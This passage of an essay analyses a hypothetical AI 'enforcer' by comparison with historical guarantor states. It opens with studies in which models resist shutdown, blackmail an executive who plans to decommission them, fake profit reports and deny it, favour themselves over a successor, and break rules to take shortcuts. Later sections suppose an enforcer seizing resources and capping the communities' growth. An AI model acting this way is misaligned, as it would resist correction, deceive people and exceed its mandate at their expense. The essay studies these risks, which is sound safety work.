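The models may have resisted shutdown only because they were trying to finish their task. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same kind of test and concluded that the model was making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main task. The resistance vanished when the instructions clearly gave priority to shutdown. According to Thorstad, it also vanished in three leading models when the team told them that a more capable system would replace them. A model trying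 to preserve itself would presumably have resisted more after being told that.

This explanation is only partly reassuring about an enforcer. A maths test ends after the last problem, but an enforcer's task never ends, so shutdown would always interrupt it. If the models resisted shutdown because it got in the way of a task, an enforcer might resist for the same reason. Encouragingly, a clear order of priorities nearly always changed what the models did.

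Models have behaved worse in more dramatic scenarios. *The Law of Stop* describes an Anthropic study that placed leading models in a simulated company where an executive planned to decommission them. The models blackmailed the executive in 79% to 96% of runs. In another study, AI agents doing financial work faked profit reports when they faced dismissal, then denied it. Both scenarios put the models under strong pressure, and some models may have been acting out the story they seemed to be in.

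Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, came closer to the question of a successor. They asked 23 models whether an organisation should replace an AI system with one that scored slightly better on average. Each model judged the same 1,000 cases twice, once as the system in use and once as its possible replacement. The researchers counted how often a model recommended itself both times, which a consistent judge would never do. Most of the models did so in more than 40% of cases. One version of Grok 4 did so in 78%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 3.5%.

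The bias was strongest when the new system was less than two percentage points better, which left the most room for excuses. More reasoning reduced it. One version of the Qwen3 model reversed itself in 77% of cases, compared with 33% for a version trained to reason at length. Describing the successor as a continuation of the same system also helped, which suggests that distinguishing a system from its office can affect what a model recommends. But a model could get a high score by arguing for whichever side it was on, without caring about survival. Either way, founders would be unwise to let an enforcer decide whether it should be replaced, especially in close cases.

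University of California research found that models sometimes try to keep other models running too, a behavior called "peer preservation" (Fortune, 2026). The researchers suggested that the models might be copying human concern for others or have a general aversion to harming other agents. Having two enforcers oversee each other would be a weaker safeguard if each was reluctant to see the other shut down.

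In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested models on more ordinary office work and found much lower rates. They gave ten models seven tasks, such as preventing a cloud service from slowing down when its budget ran short. Each task had an official route and a shortcut, which in most versions was against the rules. Some shortcuts took another team's resources, and others prevented a shutdown. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases, and the other eight models took a shortcut in only about 2% of their runs.

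Whether the models could succeed honestly mattered most. When the researchers blocked the official route, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical made no comparable difference. If an enforcer behaved at all like this, giving it too little to do its job would also be dangerous, because it could then keep the peace only by taking what its mandate didn't allow.

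## How did human guarantors' needs set them against those they guaranteed?

States that promised to protect others have needed money, harbours and airfields to do it, and the people they protected often resented what they took. But states also want things for themselves, such as trade or an advantage over a rival, and can easily claim that protection requires them. A guarantee-driven need is something a guarantor must have to keep its promise. One can identify such needs by asking whether a state that wanted only to keep its promise would have taken the same thing.

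### Athens and the Delian League

In 478 BC, after the Greeks had driven out a Persian invasion, many cities around the Aegean asked Athens to lead them in continuing the war. Historians call this alliance the Delian League because its treasury and council were on the island of Delos. Athens wasn't strictly a guarantor, since it didn't guarantee anyone's constitution, but the members relied on it for much the same protection. According to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a work from Aristotle's school, they sank lumps of iron in the sea when they swore their oaths. Historians usually take this to mean that the oaths would bind them until the iron floated.

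The main source is the *History of the Peloponnesian War* by Thucydides, an Athenian general. In book 1 he explains that Athens decided which members would supply ships and which would pay money, known as tribute. The first assessment was 460 talents of silver a year, a talent being about 26 kilograms. Thucydides gives one talent as a month's pay for a warship's crew on a later expedition. Plutarch, who wrote more than five centuries afterwards, reports that Athens kept sixty warships at sea for eight months of every year. At a talent a month each, their crews would have cost 480 talents a year. Crews may have earned less in the early years, but the tribute was roughly what a standing fleet would need.

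Naxos, one of the larger islands, tried to leave the league in about 470 BC. Athens besieged it and forced it back in. Thucydides calls it the first allied city to lose its freedom in violation of the league's established terms. He doesn't explain why Naxos wanted to leave, but he says such revolts generally arose because members fell behind with their money or ships, or refused to serve, and the Athenians enforced these obligations strictly on people who weren't used to hard service. He also blames the members, most of whom disliked campaigning far from home and chose to pay instead of sending ships. Their money enlarged the Athenian navy, and when they rebelled they had neither the ships nor the experience to resist it.

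Part of this conflict came from the task itself. Persia still had a large fleet, and a city that left the league would still enjoy its protection while others paid for it. If Naxos stopped paying, other cities could do the same. Even if Athens had cared only about keeping Persia out, it would have had a reason to hold the league together, though it could have tried gentler methods than a siege. This excuse weakened soon afterwards, when the league destroyed a Persian fleet at the river Eurymedon in southern Asia Minor.

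The revolt of Thasos, in about 465 BC, had less to do with Persia. Thasos, an island in the northern Aegean, quarrelled with Athens over the island's trading posts on the mainland opposite and a mine it controlled. After a siege that lasted into a third year, Thasos had to pull down its walls, hand over its ships, pay tribute and give up the mine and its mainland territory. Athens could have spent the tribute on the fleet, but a state that wanted only to protect the Aegean from Persia had no need to take the mine.

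In 454 BC the Athenians moved the treasury from Delos to Athens. Thucydides does not mention the move, but Plutarch does, and inscriptions that begin that year record the one-sixtieth of each payment that went to the goddess Athena. The official reason was that the Persians might seize the money. Athens had just lost a large force in Egypt and Delos was hard to defend, so the danger may have been real. But the move also left the members with no practical control over the money they had paid.

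Pericles, the leading Athenian politician of the time, then began the Parthenon and other buildings on the Acropolis. In Plutarch's account, his opponents complained that Athens was decorating itself with money the Greeks had contributed for a war. Pericles answered that the members supplied only money, not horses, ships or soldiers, and that money belongs to those who receive it as long as they deliver what it pays for. Historians disagree about how much of the tribute went into the buildings, but the amount didn't matter to Pericles' argument. By his reasoning, a protector that found a cheaper way to do its job could keep the savings, and the members had no claim to lower payments even if the danger from Persia faded.

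In book 2, Thucydides has Pericles count Athens' resources at the start of the war with Sparta in 431 BC. The city was receiving about 600 talents a year in tribute from its allies and had 6,000 talents of coined silver in reserve.

Thucydides gives the Athenians a serious defence in a speech by their envoys at Sparta before the war, though he composed such speeches himself, partly from what he had heard and partly from what he thought the occasion required. The envoys point out that the allies had asked Athens to lead, because Sparta didn't want to finish the war against Persia. They say Athens extended its power first out of fear, then for honour, and later out of self-interest as well. By the time many allies hated Athens and some had revolted, it no longer seemed safe to let the allies go, because any city that left would go over to Sparta. In book 2, Pericles tells the Athenians that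 their empire is now like a tyranny, which it may have been wrong to take but is dangerous to give up.

The danger that Pericles describes came from enemies Athens had made by the way it collected what it needed, not from Persia. Athens then needed more power to be safe from them. It had created this need itself, and the need grew with every revolt it put down. The original task didn't require the extra power, but Athens wasn't simply being greedy in seeking it.

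### Cuba and Guantánamo

The United States defeated Spain in Cuba in 1898 and occupied the island, which Congress had promised beforehand not to keep. In March 1901 Congress passed the Platt Amendment, which set the terms on which the army would leave. Cuba had to add these terms to its constitution and then accept them in a permanent treaty. It could not sign any treaty with a foreign power that would impair its independence, or take on debts that its ordinary revenues couldn't repay. Article III gave the United States the right to intervene to preserve Cuba's independence and to maintain a government able to protect life, property and liberty.

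Under Article VII, Cuba had to sell or lease land to the United States for coaling or naval stations. The reason given was "to enable the United States to maintain the independence of Cuba" and to protect the Cuban people, "as well as for its own defense". The article therefore justified the land both by the guarantee and by the United States' own defense.

The promise to protect Cuba gave the United States some reason to want a naval station there. Warships of the time burned coal and had to refuel often. The United States could protect the western end of the island from its existing station at Key West, Florida, about 90 miles from Havana, but the eastern end was hundreds of miles further away, and a base there would have helped against an invader. The Americans chose Guantánamo Bay, in the south-east. The bay is also near the Windward Passage, the main route from the American east coast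 to the Caribbean and to the canal that the United States was planning in Central America, so the harbour would have been attractive even without the promise to Cuba.

Elihu Root, the Secretary of War, assured the Cubans that the right to intervene meant formal action on serious grounds, not meddling in their government. The fear of European intervention behind that right had a real basis. In the winter of 1902, British, German and Italian warships blockaded Venezuela over unpaid debts, and a bankrupt Cuba could have faced the same treatment. Delegates to the Cuban constitutional convention accepted the terms in June 1901 by 16 votes to 11, knowing that the occupation would otherwise continue. Leonard Wood, the American general who governed the island, admitted privately to President Theodore Roosevelt that the amendment left Cuba "little or no independence".

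In 1903 the United States leased Guantánamo and a second harbour from Cuba for $2,000 a year in total, though it soon gave up the second. The lease was to last as long as the United States needed the land for coaling and naval stations. Under its terms Cuba kept "ultimate sovereignty", while the United States received "complete jurisdiction and control".

The right to intervene caused trouble first. In 1906, after a disputed election, opponents of President Tomás Estrada Palma rebelled. He asked Washington for troops and resigned, and the Americans governed Cuba until January 1909. No foreign power was threatening the island. Article III gave both sides a reason to let the quarrel get worse, because the president could call in the Americans instead of compromising, and the rebels could hope American officials would hold a new election. American forces came back in 1912 and 1917.

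The two governments cancelled the 1903 treaty in 1934, and with it the right to intervene, but they left the lease in force. It ends only if both agree to end it or if the United States abandons the base. After the guarantee ended, the United States still held the land that Cuba had provided for its own protection. A state that had wanted the harbour only to keep its promise would have returned it that year.

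Cuba's government has demanded the return of the American base at Guantánamo Bay since the revolution of 1959, and has refused to cash any rent cheque after the first. The lease of 1903 allowed only coaling and naval stations, but Cuba has never had a practical way to enforce that limit. In 2002 the United States began to hold terrorism suspects at the base, partly because officials hoped that American courts would have no authority on Cuban soil.

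### Two treaties for Cyprus

Cyprus was a British colony until 1960. About four-fifths of its people were Greek Cypriots, many of whom wanted union with Greece, and most of the rest were Turkish Cypriots, many of whom preferred partition. The settlement that made the island independent ruled out both.

In the *Treaty of Guarantee* (1960, full text published by the Greek Ministry of Foreign Affairs), Cyprus promised to respect its own constitution and not to unite with any other state. Greece, Turkey and Britain guaranteed its independence, territory and security, and the basic articles of its constitution. If anyone broke the treaty, the guarantors had to consult one another. If they couldn't agree on joint action, each had the right to act alone, but only "with the sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs" the treaty had created.

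A separate Treaty of Establishment gave the new republic the whole island except two areas, Akrotiri and Dhekelia, which stayed under British sovereignty as military bases. They cover about 254 square kilometres, or 3% of the island. Britain also kept the right to fly military aircraft over the rest of Cyprus with almost no restrictions, and to use 31 smaller sites and six training areas outside the bases. The Treaty of Guarantee made Britain a guarantor of Cyprus, but its Article III also required Cyprus, Greece and Turkey to respect the base areas and guarantee Britain's use of its rights.

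Britain's bases had little to do with protecting Cyprus. Keith Kyle's *British Policy on Cyprus 1974-2002* cites a Ministry of Defence list from December 1963, drawn up after the prime minister, Alec Douglas-Home, asked what the bases were for. They provided a launch pad for nuclear operations near the Soviet Union's southern frontier, a reserve staging post for the Middle East, and an advance base for British forces in the eastern Mediterranean. Douglas-Home found these needs "rather thin". One of his private secretaries suggested looking for a decent way to end the whole commitment, since the constitution had by then broken down.

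Kyle thought the ministry had left out the bases' most valuable use, intercepting communications. The intelligence gave Britain standing with the United States, and whenever British ministers considered giving up the bases to save money, Washington pressed them to stay. Kyle judged that the bases had begun as a means to a strategy, but soon "the only strategy was to keep the bases". A Britain that wanted only to keep its promise to Cyprus might well have asked for an airfield and a garrison, but it would not have needed a nuclear launch pad, a listening post or sovereignty.

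### Why Britain did not intervene in 1974

On 15 July 1974 the military government of Greece, one of Cyprus's guarantors, backed a coup that drove out the Cypriot president, Archbishop Makarios. Nikos Sampson, who supported union with Greece, replaced him. Turkey's prime minister, Bülent Ecevit, flew to London and proposed that Britain and Turkey intervene together, using the British bases. Britain refused. According to UNFICYP, the United Nations force in Cyprus, Turkey invaded the north of the island on 20 July and invoked the Treaty of Guarantee. Sampson and the Greek military government both fell within days. Peace talks in Geneva failed, and in August the Turkish army advanced again and occupied about a third of the island.

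The bases gave Britain a garrison on the island, which it increased from 3,000 to 5,500 men, but also interests that intervening could damage. Kyle explains that joining Turkey would probably have destroyed years of diplomacy to make the British presence acceptable to Greek Cypriots. Acting alone against the coup might have started another guerrilla war like the one Britain fought there in the 1950s. Any fighting could also have endangered thousands of British residents and tourists. When the Defence Secretary answered questions about the reinforcements that July, he based his assessment of the forces needed on the security of the base, according to Hansard (1974), the official record of Parliament.

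Other reasons had nothing to do with the bases. James Callaghan, the Foreign Secretary, remembered the failed attack on Egypt during the Suez crisis of 1956 and wouldn't act without American support. He wanted to plan for a second Turkish advance, but Henry Kissinger, the American Secretary of State, refused to take part and warned him against further announcements of British military activity. Lord Carver, the head of the armed forces, advised that Britain would need a much stronger force if it might have to fight Turkey. The Spectator's military correspondent (1974) doubted whether Britain could still have intervened even if it had wanted to.

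The RAF did rescue Makarios by helicopter, and about 24,000 Greek and Turkish Cypriots took refuge inside the British bases. During the fighting for Famagusta, British armour faced Turkish armour at the edge of Dhekelia until the Turks withdrew. So Britain held the border of its own territory, a much smaller task than holding the republic's.

On 19 May 1976, a House of Commons committee published its finding that Britain had had "a legal right, a moral obligation and the military capacity to intervene". Four members supported this conclusion and one, Sir George Sinclair, opposed it. Sinclair, a former deputy governor of Cyprus, feared that a British attack would have rallied Greek Cypriots behind Sampson.

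The government rejected the report the same day. Roy Hattersley, a Foreign Office minister, told the House that the committee had ignored evidence that intervention was "neither right nor possible", according to Hansard (1976). In an earlier debate, recorded in Hansard (1975), Callaghan had argued in the government's legal defence that the treaty obliged Britain to consult the other guarantors and that it had done its best, but that nobody could force them to agree.

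Callaghan was right about the wording of the treaty, since Article IV requires consultation but only permits action. The committee's claim about a moral obligation is harder to dismiss, because many people in Britain felt that their country owed the island something in return for keeping bases there. Whether Britain had the military capacity to intervene probably depends on the date. Kyle thought that a quick move in the first hours after the coup might have succeeded, if Britain had been willing to gamble on Makarios's popularity. By August, intervening would have meant fighting the Turkish army without American help.

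Turkey could make a better case for its first landing than for what followed. There had been a coup against the constitution, Turkey had asked Britain to act with it, and Turkish Cypriots had suffered oppression and violence in the years before. But *International Law on the Turkish Military Intervention of Cyprus*, by Kareklas, argues that the treaty gives no express right to intervene by force. In a 1987 debate recorded in Hansard, the Conservative MP William Shelton accepted that one could regard the first landing as proper under the treaty, but he objected that Turkey stayed when the coup collapsed. An accompanying treaty had let Turkey keep 650 soldiers on the island, and Shelton put the number in 1987 at between 20,000 and 40,000.

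Some of those troops met a need for protection, since Shelton conceded that many people in the north would feel afraid if the troops left. But the treaty allowed each guarantor to act only to restore the original settlement, and all three had promised to prohibit any activity aimed at partition. Turkey's army instead divided the island by holding a third of it for Turkish Cypriots alone. Greece wanted union with Cyprus, which the treaty banned, and no duty to protect Cyprus could have required the coup.

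### The dispute over the bases since March 2026

The bases themselves caused little conflict for decades. Makarios tolerated them while appearing at conferences of non-aligned states, and Kyle found that by the early 2000s nobody had launched a large campaign against them. That changed in 2026, during the United States and Israel's war against Iran.

Shortly after midnight on 2 March, an Iranian-made drone hit a hangar at RAF Akrotiri. The strike did little damage and hurt nobody. It was the first attack on the base since 1986, according to Reuters' *Suspected drone strike hits British air base in Cyprus* (2026). The British Ministry of Defence at first thought the drone had come from Lebanon or Iraq. In April it told Parliament, in an answer headed *Iran* (2026), that the wreckage was too damaged to show exactly where the drone was launched.

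The day before the strike, the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had agreed to let American forces use British bases to attack Iran's missile sites. Officials later specified that he meant bases in England and the Indian Ocean. In AP's *What to know about the recent drone strike on a UK base* (2026), two senior Cypriot officials also complained that Britain had given their government no warning, although sirens had sounded at Akrotiri before the drone arrived and a village of about 1,000 people was close by.

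Some 10,000 Cypriots live inside the base areas, under British police and courts, and many more live near enough to worry. In *Anger in Cyprus as Iran war spotlights 'colonial' UK bases* (Birchard, 2026), a Limassol resident says the country has become a target because of the bases. Britain says the bases help protect its citizens and allies in the region, and it had sent radar, fighter jets and 400 extra air defence personnel to Cyprus since January. The bases also employ thousands of Cypriots. But Cyprus would need less of this protection if the bases weren't there to attract attacks, so the extra forces partly defend the bases themselves, much as Athens needed part of its power to hold down its allies.

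Cypriots didn't object to all foreign forces. France, Spain, Italy, the Netherlands and Greece sent ships and other equipment after the strike, and Birchard found that people viewed them with much less suspicion. One Cypriot political scientist said the countries had had some contact beforehand about what each should send. Britain, by contrast, doesn't need Cyprus's agreement for any particular use of Akrotiri. Successive Cypriot governments have said that Britain would tell them about military action from the bases, but AP described this as more of a courtesy than an obligation.

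Cyprus has gradually asked for more. In March, President Nikos Christodoulides called the British bases a "colonial consequence" and wanted a frank discussion about them. His government said it was not considering abolition for the time being. Officials wanted more information about what happened there, and they didn't rule out an arrangement like the one Britain had reached with Mauritius in 2025. Under that agreement, Britain would hand over sovereignty of the Chagos Islands and pay an average of £101 million a year to lease back the base on Diego Garcia for at least 99 years. By November, Christodoulides was telling The Observer that "we must end this colonial legacy". On 1 December, in New York, he again called for Britain to withdraw, according to Xinhua's *Cypriot president reiterates call for withdrawal of British bases* (2026).

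Britain has not changed its position on sovereignty over the bases. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, called their legal status "rock solid" and "non-negotiable" in April, according to the Cyprus Mail's *British bases status not up for negotiation minister says* (2026). After a visit to London in July, the Cypriot foreign minister announced that the two governments had agreed to advance discussions on issues concerning the bases, and Christodoulides said in November that Britain "has not ruled out discussing" their status, as the Cyprus Mail's *Christodoulides* (2026) reported. Xinhua's account of 2 December still describes Britain as refusing any change in status. As of early December 2026, Britain seems willing to discuss how it uses the bases and works with Cyprus, but not who owns them.

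The island's division complicates any change to the bases. Mehmet Ali Talat, a former leader of the Turkish Cypriots, told the Cyprus Mail that the bases should certainly go after a settlement but couldn't go before one, because his side would never accept the Greek Cypriot leadership deciding the matter alone. The guarantee's failure to prevent the division has therefore helped to keep the guarantor's bases in place.

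A lease might ease the dispute, since Britain would recognise that the land belongs to Cyprus and pay for its use. But the United States also holds Guantánamo under a lease, and Cuba has been unable to end it. The outcome for Cyprus would depend on whether the lease had an end date and whether Cyprus could refuse particular uses.

### Belgium, a guarantee without a base

In all three cases a guarantor held something that belonged to the people it protected. Belgium's guarantors held nothing of Belgium's, so its case helps show how much of the trouble came from such holdings. In the Treaty of London of 1839, Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia guaranteed Belgium's independence and permanent neutrality. They received no tribute or land for bases, and Belgium kept its own army. The German Empire, which Prussia led from 1871, inherited Prussia's promise.

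The arrangement held for 75 years. Its serious test came in 1870, when France and Prussia went to war next door. Britain signed a separate treaty with each, promising to join its side if the other invaded Belgium, and neither invaded.

In 1914 Germany planned to defeat France quickly, before Russia could deploy its full army. The French had fortified their border with Germany, so the German army intended to go around the fortresses through Belgium. On 2 August the German government demanded free passage. It falsely claimed that France was about to march through Belgium, and offered to leave after the war and pay for any damage. Belgium refused, and German troops crossed the border on 4 August.

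The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told parliament the same day that the invasion broke international law, that Germany had acted from necessity, and that it would right the wrong once it had reached its military goal. He did not claim that the guarantee had required the invasion. The necessity came entirely from Germany's war with France and Russia, and a guarantor without enemies of its own would not have needed to march through the country it guaranteed.

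Belgium shows that a guarantor can turn on a state it has promised to protect without needing anything from it for the guarantee. Cyprus suggests the same. All three of its guarantors had forces on the island, and Britain had by far the largest permanent holding. But Greece, with 940 soldiers there, backed the coup, and Turkey, with 650, went on to occupy a third of the country. What a guarantor is allowed to hold seems to predict long disputes over land and money better than it predicts invasion.

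But a guarantor with no forces nearby may be unable to help. Britain declared war on Germany over the invasion of Belgium on the day it began, but its army first fought there on 23 August, at Mons, three days after the Germans entered Brussels. The Germans occupied most of the country for the next four years. After the war, Belgium gave up neutrality, and in 1920 it signed a military agreement with France.

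## Would an AI enforcer's needs set it against the communities in the same way?

An AI enforcer would have no homeland to defend, so it could lack Germany's motive for invading Belgium. It would share other motives with human guarantors and have two that they never had.

| Motive | Historical example | Would an enforcer have it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pleasing voters | Pericles defended spending the allies' money on buildings in Athens | It could lack this |
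| Prestige | Intelligence from Cyprus gave Britain standing in Washington | It could lack this |
| Trade | Athens took the mine at Thasos | It could lack this |
| Outside wars | Germany crossed Belgium to attack France | It could lack this |
| Income | Athens collected tribute | Yes, as energy, hardware or money |
| Sites | The United States kept Guantánamo | Yes, for sensors and forces |
| Survival | Athens feared what its allies would do if it let them go | Yes, at least for the office |
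| Computing power | None | Yes |
| Control of rival AIs | None | Yes |

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993), an economic theory of why rulers protect or rob their subjects, argues that autocrats harm society most by pursuing military power, international prestige and larger domains. An AI enforcer could do without prestige, but its founders give it military power on purpose, and it may want a larger domain if resources outside its current one help it protect the communities.

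The enforcer's design could also give it some motives it might otherwise have lacked. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests a variant in which an American and a Chinese enforcer oversee each other. Each would then have a rival, and founders who expected it to take their side.

Some of the motives an AI enforcer would lack have also protected people. Many British voters felt their country owed Cyprus something for the bases, and an enforcer would have no voters to shame it. A state that fears a foreign enemy has a reason to want strong allies, but an enforcer without outside enemies gains nothing from its communities' strength.

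### Wanting the same energy and land

The Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth, as *On Eating the Sun* points out. An enforcer has to stay near the communities it polices, so its best source of energy is the Sun, which those communities already share.

Suppose the enforcer wants to build solar collectors near Mercury, where each square metre catches nearly seven times as much sunlight as it would near Earth. The planet could supply the metal. If a community has already settled Mercury for the same reasons, either one of them has to give way or they have to divide the planet.

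An enforcer can also cause hardship without seizing anything. The more demanding surveillance system described earlier would use over a fifth of the world's electricity. If the enforcer bought that much on the open market, everyone's bills would rise, and the poorest communities would suffer most.

### Holding the communities back

When the communities grow stronger, an enforcer can keep its lead by growing too or by stopping them. Stopping them often takes fewer resources, especially in space. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an online essay about rivalry between nations, argues that Earth's entire economy couldn't compete with a Dyson swarm, a vast cloud of solar collectors around the Sun, and that whoever owned the swarm would control the future.

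Suppose an enforcer has 60 units of force, and a community lands a factory on an asteroid that can build copies of itself. The factory and its copies could produce 1 unit of force in the first year, and this doubles every year. The enforcer is still nearly twice as strong after five doublings, when the community has 32 units, but it is weaker after the sixth, when the community has 64. The enforcer could close the first factory with almost no effort, but if it waited six years, it might face a war it could lose.

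Human rulers have held back roads and railways for similar reasons. *When is a State Predatory?* (Robinson, 2001) describes how President Mobutu of Zaire let the road network shrink from 90,000 miles at independence to 6,000, because he thought roads would help people organise against him. In the early nineteenth century, the governments of Russia and Austria feared that railways would spread revolution. By 1850 Russia had 501 kilometres of track and Austria-Hungary 1,357, compared with 9,797 in Britain.

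*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2002) presents a model in which elites block development only when they face little political competition but their power is still under threat. Firmly entrenched elites can let the economy grow without much risk to their power. An enforcer would therefore be most tempted to cap the communities' growth when it was only slightly ahead of them. If its founders kept it small to protect the communities, they would give it more reason to limit that growth.

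Acemoglu and Robinson also found that a threat from abroad can make rulers less inclined to block development. Russia changed its policy in the 1850s, the decade it lost the Crimean War. An enforcer with no foreign enemies would never face that pressure.

A cap on AI could do more harm than a cap on weapons. When Athens confiscated the ships of Thasos, the island lost its navy but could still farm and trade. A community that can't train advanced AI may also lose the medicines, inventions and cheap goods that the AI would have produced.

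Suppose communities submit 10,000 new AI systems a year for the enforcer to audit. One in 100 is dangerous, and the audit misses one dangerous system in 100, so on average one gets through each year. If the enforcer approves only 1,000 of those that pass, chosen at random, a dangerous system gets through about once every ten years. The enforcer would also turn down about 8,900 harmless systems a year, some of which might have saved lives, but if it counts only breaches, it would still prefer this policy.

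*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* gives the enforcer a duty to improve itself, which is meant to keep its limits on what communities may do from becoming permanent. The duty helps only if the enforcer has a reason to raise those limits promptly. It would have to do research to improve its audits, and it loses nothing by refusing permission instead.

### Putting installations where they cause trouble

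The enforcer's interceptors have to be near the places where wars are likely to start. Suppose communities A and B are hostile to each other, and C, a small, peaceful community, lies between them. C is the best place for a base. If A decides to attack B, it will want to destroy the interceptors in C first, so C becomes a target in a quarrel it has nothing to do with.

Everyone benefits from the peace, but C bears most of the danger. The enforcer could move its interceptors to sea or into orbit. But if that added five minutes to its response time, an enforcer whose only goal was to prevent as many breaches as possible would leave them in C.

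C would still be better off than the villagers near Akrotiri in one respect. The British base there was a target because Britain and its allies had conflicts with others, whereas an enforcer without outside wars would be attacked only by communities that wanted to break its rules or get rid of it. The danger to C would therefore depend on how many enemies the enforcer made elsewhere, and it would make many by capping growth.

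### Treating its needs as rules

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* gives the enforcer a central duty to prevent actions that would "take away its ability to protect the world". The paper's example is a rival superintelligence, but the wording covers much more.

Suppose a community supplies a tenth of the power for the enforcer's main computing centre. In a cold winter, the community decides to keep that electricity for heating. It hasn't threatened anybody, but the enforcer can now detect fewer attacks. If the enforcer concludes that the community has reduced its ability to protect the world, it can treat the decision as a breach and use force to restore the supply.

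Forethought's enforcer could face a similar question about privacy. It has to detect attempts to stop it from monitoring the inhabitants. A community that encrypts all its messages makes that monitoring harder, even if its members only want to keep personal messages private.

The 1960 treaty guaranteeing Cyprus also protected Britain's own needs as a guarantor, by requiring Cyprus to respect the British bases. But other governments could dispute Britain's interpretation. An enforcer that interpreted its own mandate would have an interest in the outcome, and nobody could overrule it by force.

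The rules would often be unclear even without this interest. A commenter on the night-watchman essay asked what the enforcer should do if China sent police to Taiwan to arrest people. The essay suggests a panel to settle such cases. This would help if the panel had its own sources of information. Otherwise it would have to rely on the enforcer's word that the computing centre had to keep running.

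An enforcer might seize energy because it sincerely believed its mandate required it to. This may be the hardest conflict to prevent by training an enforcer to obey, because the enforcer could be trying to follow every rule rather than malfunctioning and defying its mandate.

### Whether there is enough for everyone

Energy may be so plentiful that an enforcer never needs anything the communities own. People use roughly 20 trillion watts, counting fuels as well as electricity. An enforcer that used 30 trillion watts would need about one part in 13 trillion of the Sun's output. Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute a general version of this argument to Tipler, who expected powerful agents to leave humanity alone because resources are abundant.

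They reply that abundant resources elsewhere don't protect those that are easy to take nearby, because an agent can take both. A square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on an average square metre contains about another 100 million. Anyone arguing that an indifferent agent would leave Earth alone would have to show that collecting this energy isn't worth the effort. They find this hard to believe, since people have benefited so much from collecting it. By their figures, the living matter holds only about ten days' worth of sunlight, so an agent with long-term plans would mostly want the land.

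MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes the same point with money. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault's wealth doesn't mean he will give $77 to any particular stranger, because he would also have to want to.

The reply seems right about an agent that doesn't care about the communities at all. But abundance can matter a lot if the enforcer cares even a little. In the earlier example, where every 10 units of resources halve the risk of a breach, once the enforcer has gathered 294 units from empty space, another unit lowers the risk by only about one in a trillion. It will then leave a community's unit alone if it considers the community's loss more than about a trillionth as bad as a breach.

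If extra resources stay useful for longer, with each halving of their usefulness taking twice as many units as the last, the enforcer needs about 316,000 units before so little concern for the communities is enough. Space could perhaps supply that many too. If the enforcer has no concern for the communities, no quantity is enough in either case.

Yudkowsky asks why anyone who could make an AI care about people would need the solar system to be large. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so keeping everyone alive would take about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. One answer is that designers may only partly succeed in making the AI care. An enforcer whose concern for people came out a thousand times too weak might still leave them alone if the solar system were rich in resources, but could ruin them if resources were scarce.

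Abundant resources don't remove an enforcer's reason to cap communities' growth, because the force it needs rises with the strength of the strongest coalition. A richer solar system would give everyone more to build weapons with, so the enforcer might have even more reason to stop communities from using those resources.

The energy in space will also be of little use at first. A new enforcer would probably have to rely on power stations and chip factories on Earth for years before it could build much elsewhere. During that time it would compete with the communities for the same supplies, and its lead over them might still be small.

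### Whether it would profit from their prosperity

Even if an enforcer left the communities' property alone, it might not want them to prosper. Olson argued that rulers who live off taxes have a reason to want their subjects to prosper. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, so people have little incentive to produce anything worth stealing. A "stationary bandit" stays and takes only a share each year, so people work and save more, and the bandit can end up with more than by plundering.

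Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord in the 1920s who taxed his subjects heavily but used his army to suppress other bandits. Most of his subjects apparently preferred him to the bandits who only passed through. Olson compared such a ruler to a rancher who makes sure the cattle have water.

The strength of this incentive depends on the ruler's share. If a ruler takes a third of any increase in national income, spending a dollar on roads or courts pays off as long as it raises national income by more than three dollars. The ruler must also expect to stay in power long enough to collect. A ruler who cares only about the next year will seize any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in that time.

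An enforcer funded by taxes would have a weak incentive to invest in the communities' growth. Outspending NATO by 1.5 to 1 would take a tax of about 2% of world output. At that rate, the enforcer would gain from spending a dollar on growth only if output rose by more than $50. Growth would also raise its costs. If output and the strongest coalition's military budget both doubled, the enforcer's revenue and needs would double too, leaving no surplus.

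A higher tax would give the enforcer a larger stake in the communities' success, but Olson expected a self-interested ruler to raise taxes until a further increase would shrink the economy enough to reduce revenue. If communities let an enforcer profit from their success, it might take as much as it could. Its incentive to help them prosper would also weaken whenever they were about to retire it, because it would no longer expect to collect later taxes.

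Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treated the stationary bandit as close to a profit-maximiser, which rulers such as Stalin and Mao were not. An enforcer wouldn't be one either, because it would want money only to keep the peace and so would give up any amount of revenue to remove a threat.

Robinson found that even rulers with a very large stake in their economies often ruined them. Rafael Trujillo controlled about 85% of the Dominican economy but didn't develop it much. The Somoza family owned about a third of the Nicaraguan economy, and during their rule income per person grew more slowly there than anywhere else in Latin America. The leaders who oversaw rapid growth in South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore had no comparable personal holdings. These are selected cases, but they show that a large stake isn't enough to make a ruler develop the economy.

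Robinson argues that the more a ruler gains from power, the more there is to lose with it. Suppose a railway costs 1 and adds 5 to a country's output, for a net gain of 4. The ruler pays for it and takes 40% of the extra output, which is 2. But the railway also helps opponents organise. If it makes the ruler one percentage point more likely to lose power, and the ruler would lose 200 in that case, the expected loss is 2, which leaves the ruler 1 worse off overall. The table compares this ruler with others in a similar position. Under an enforcer, the community pays for its own railway.

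| Who decides | Benefit it counts | What it pays | Expected loss from a weaker hold on power | Total | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A ruler whose power is safe | 2 | 1 | 0 | +1 | Builds the railway |
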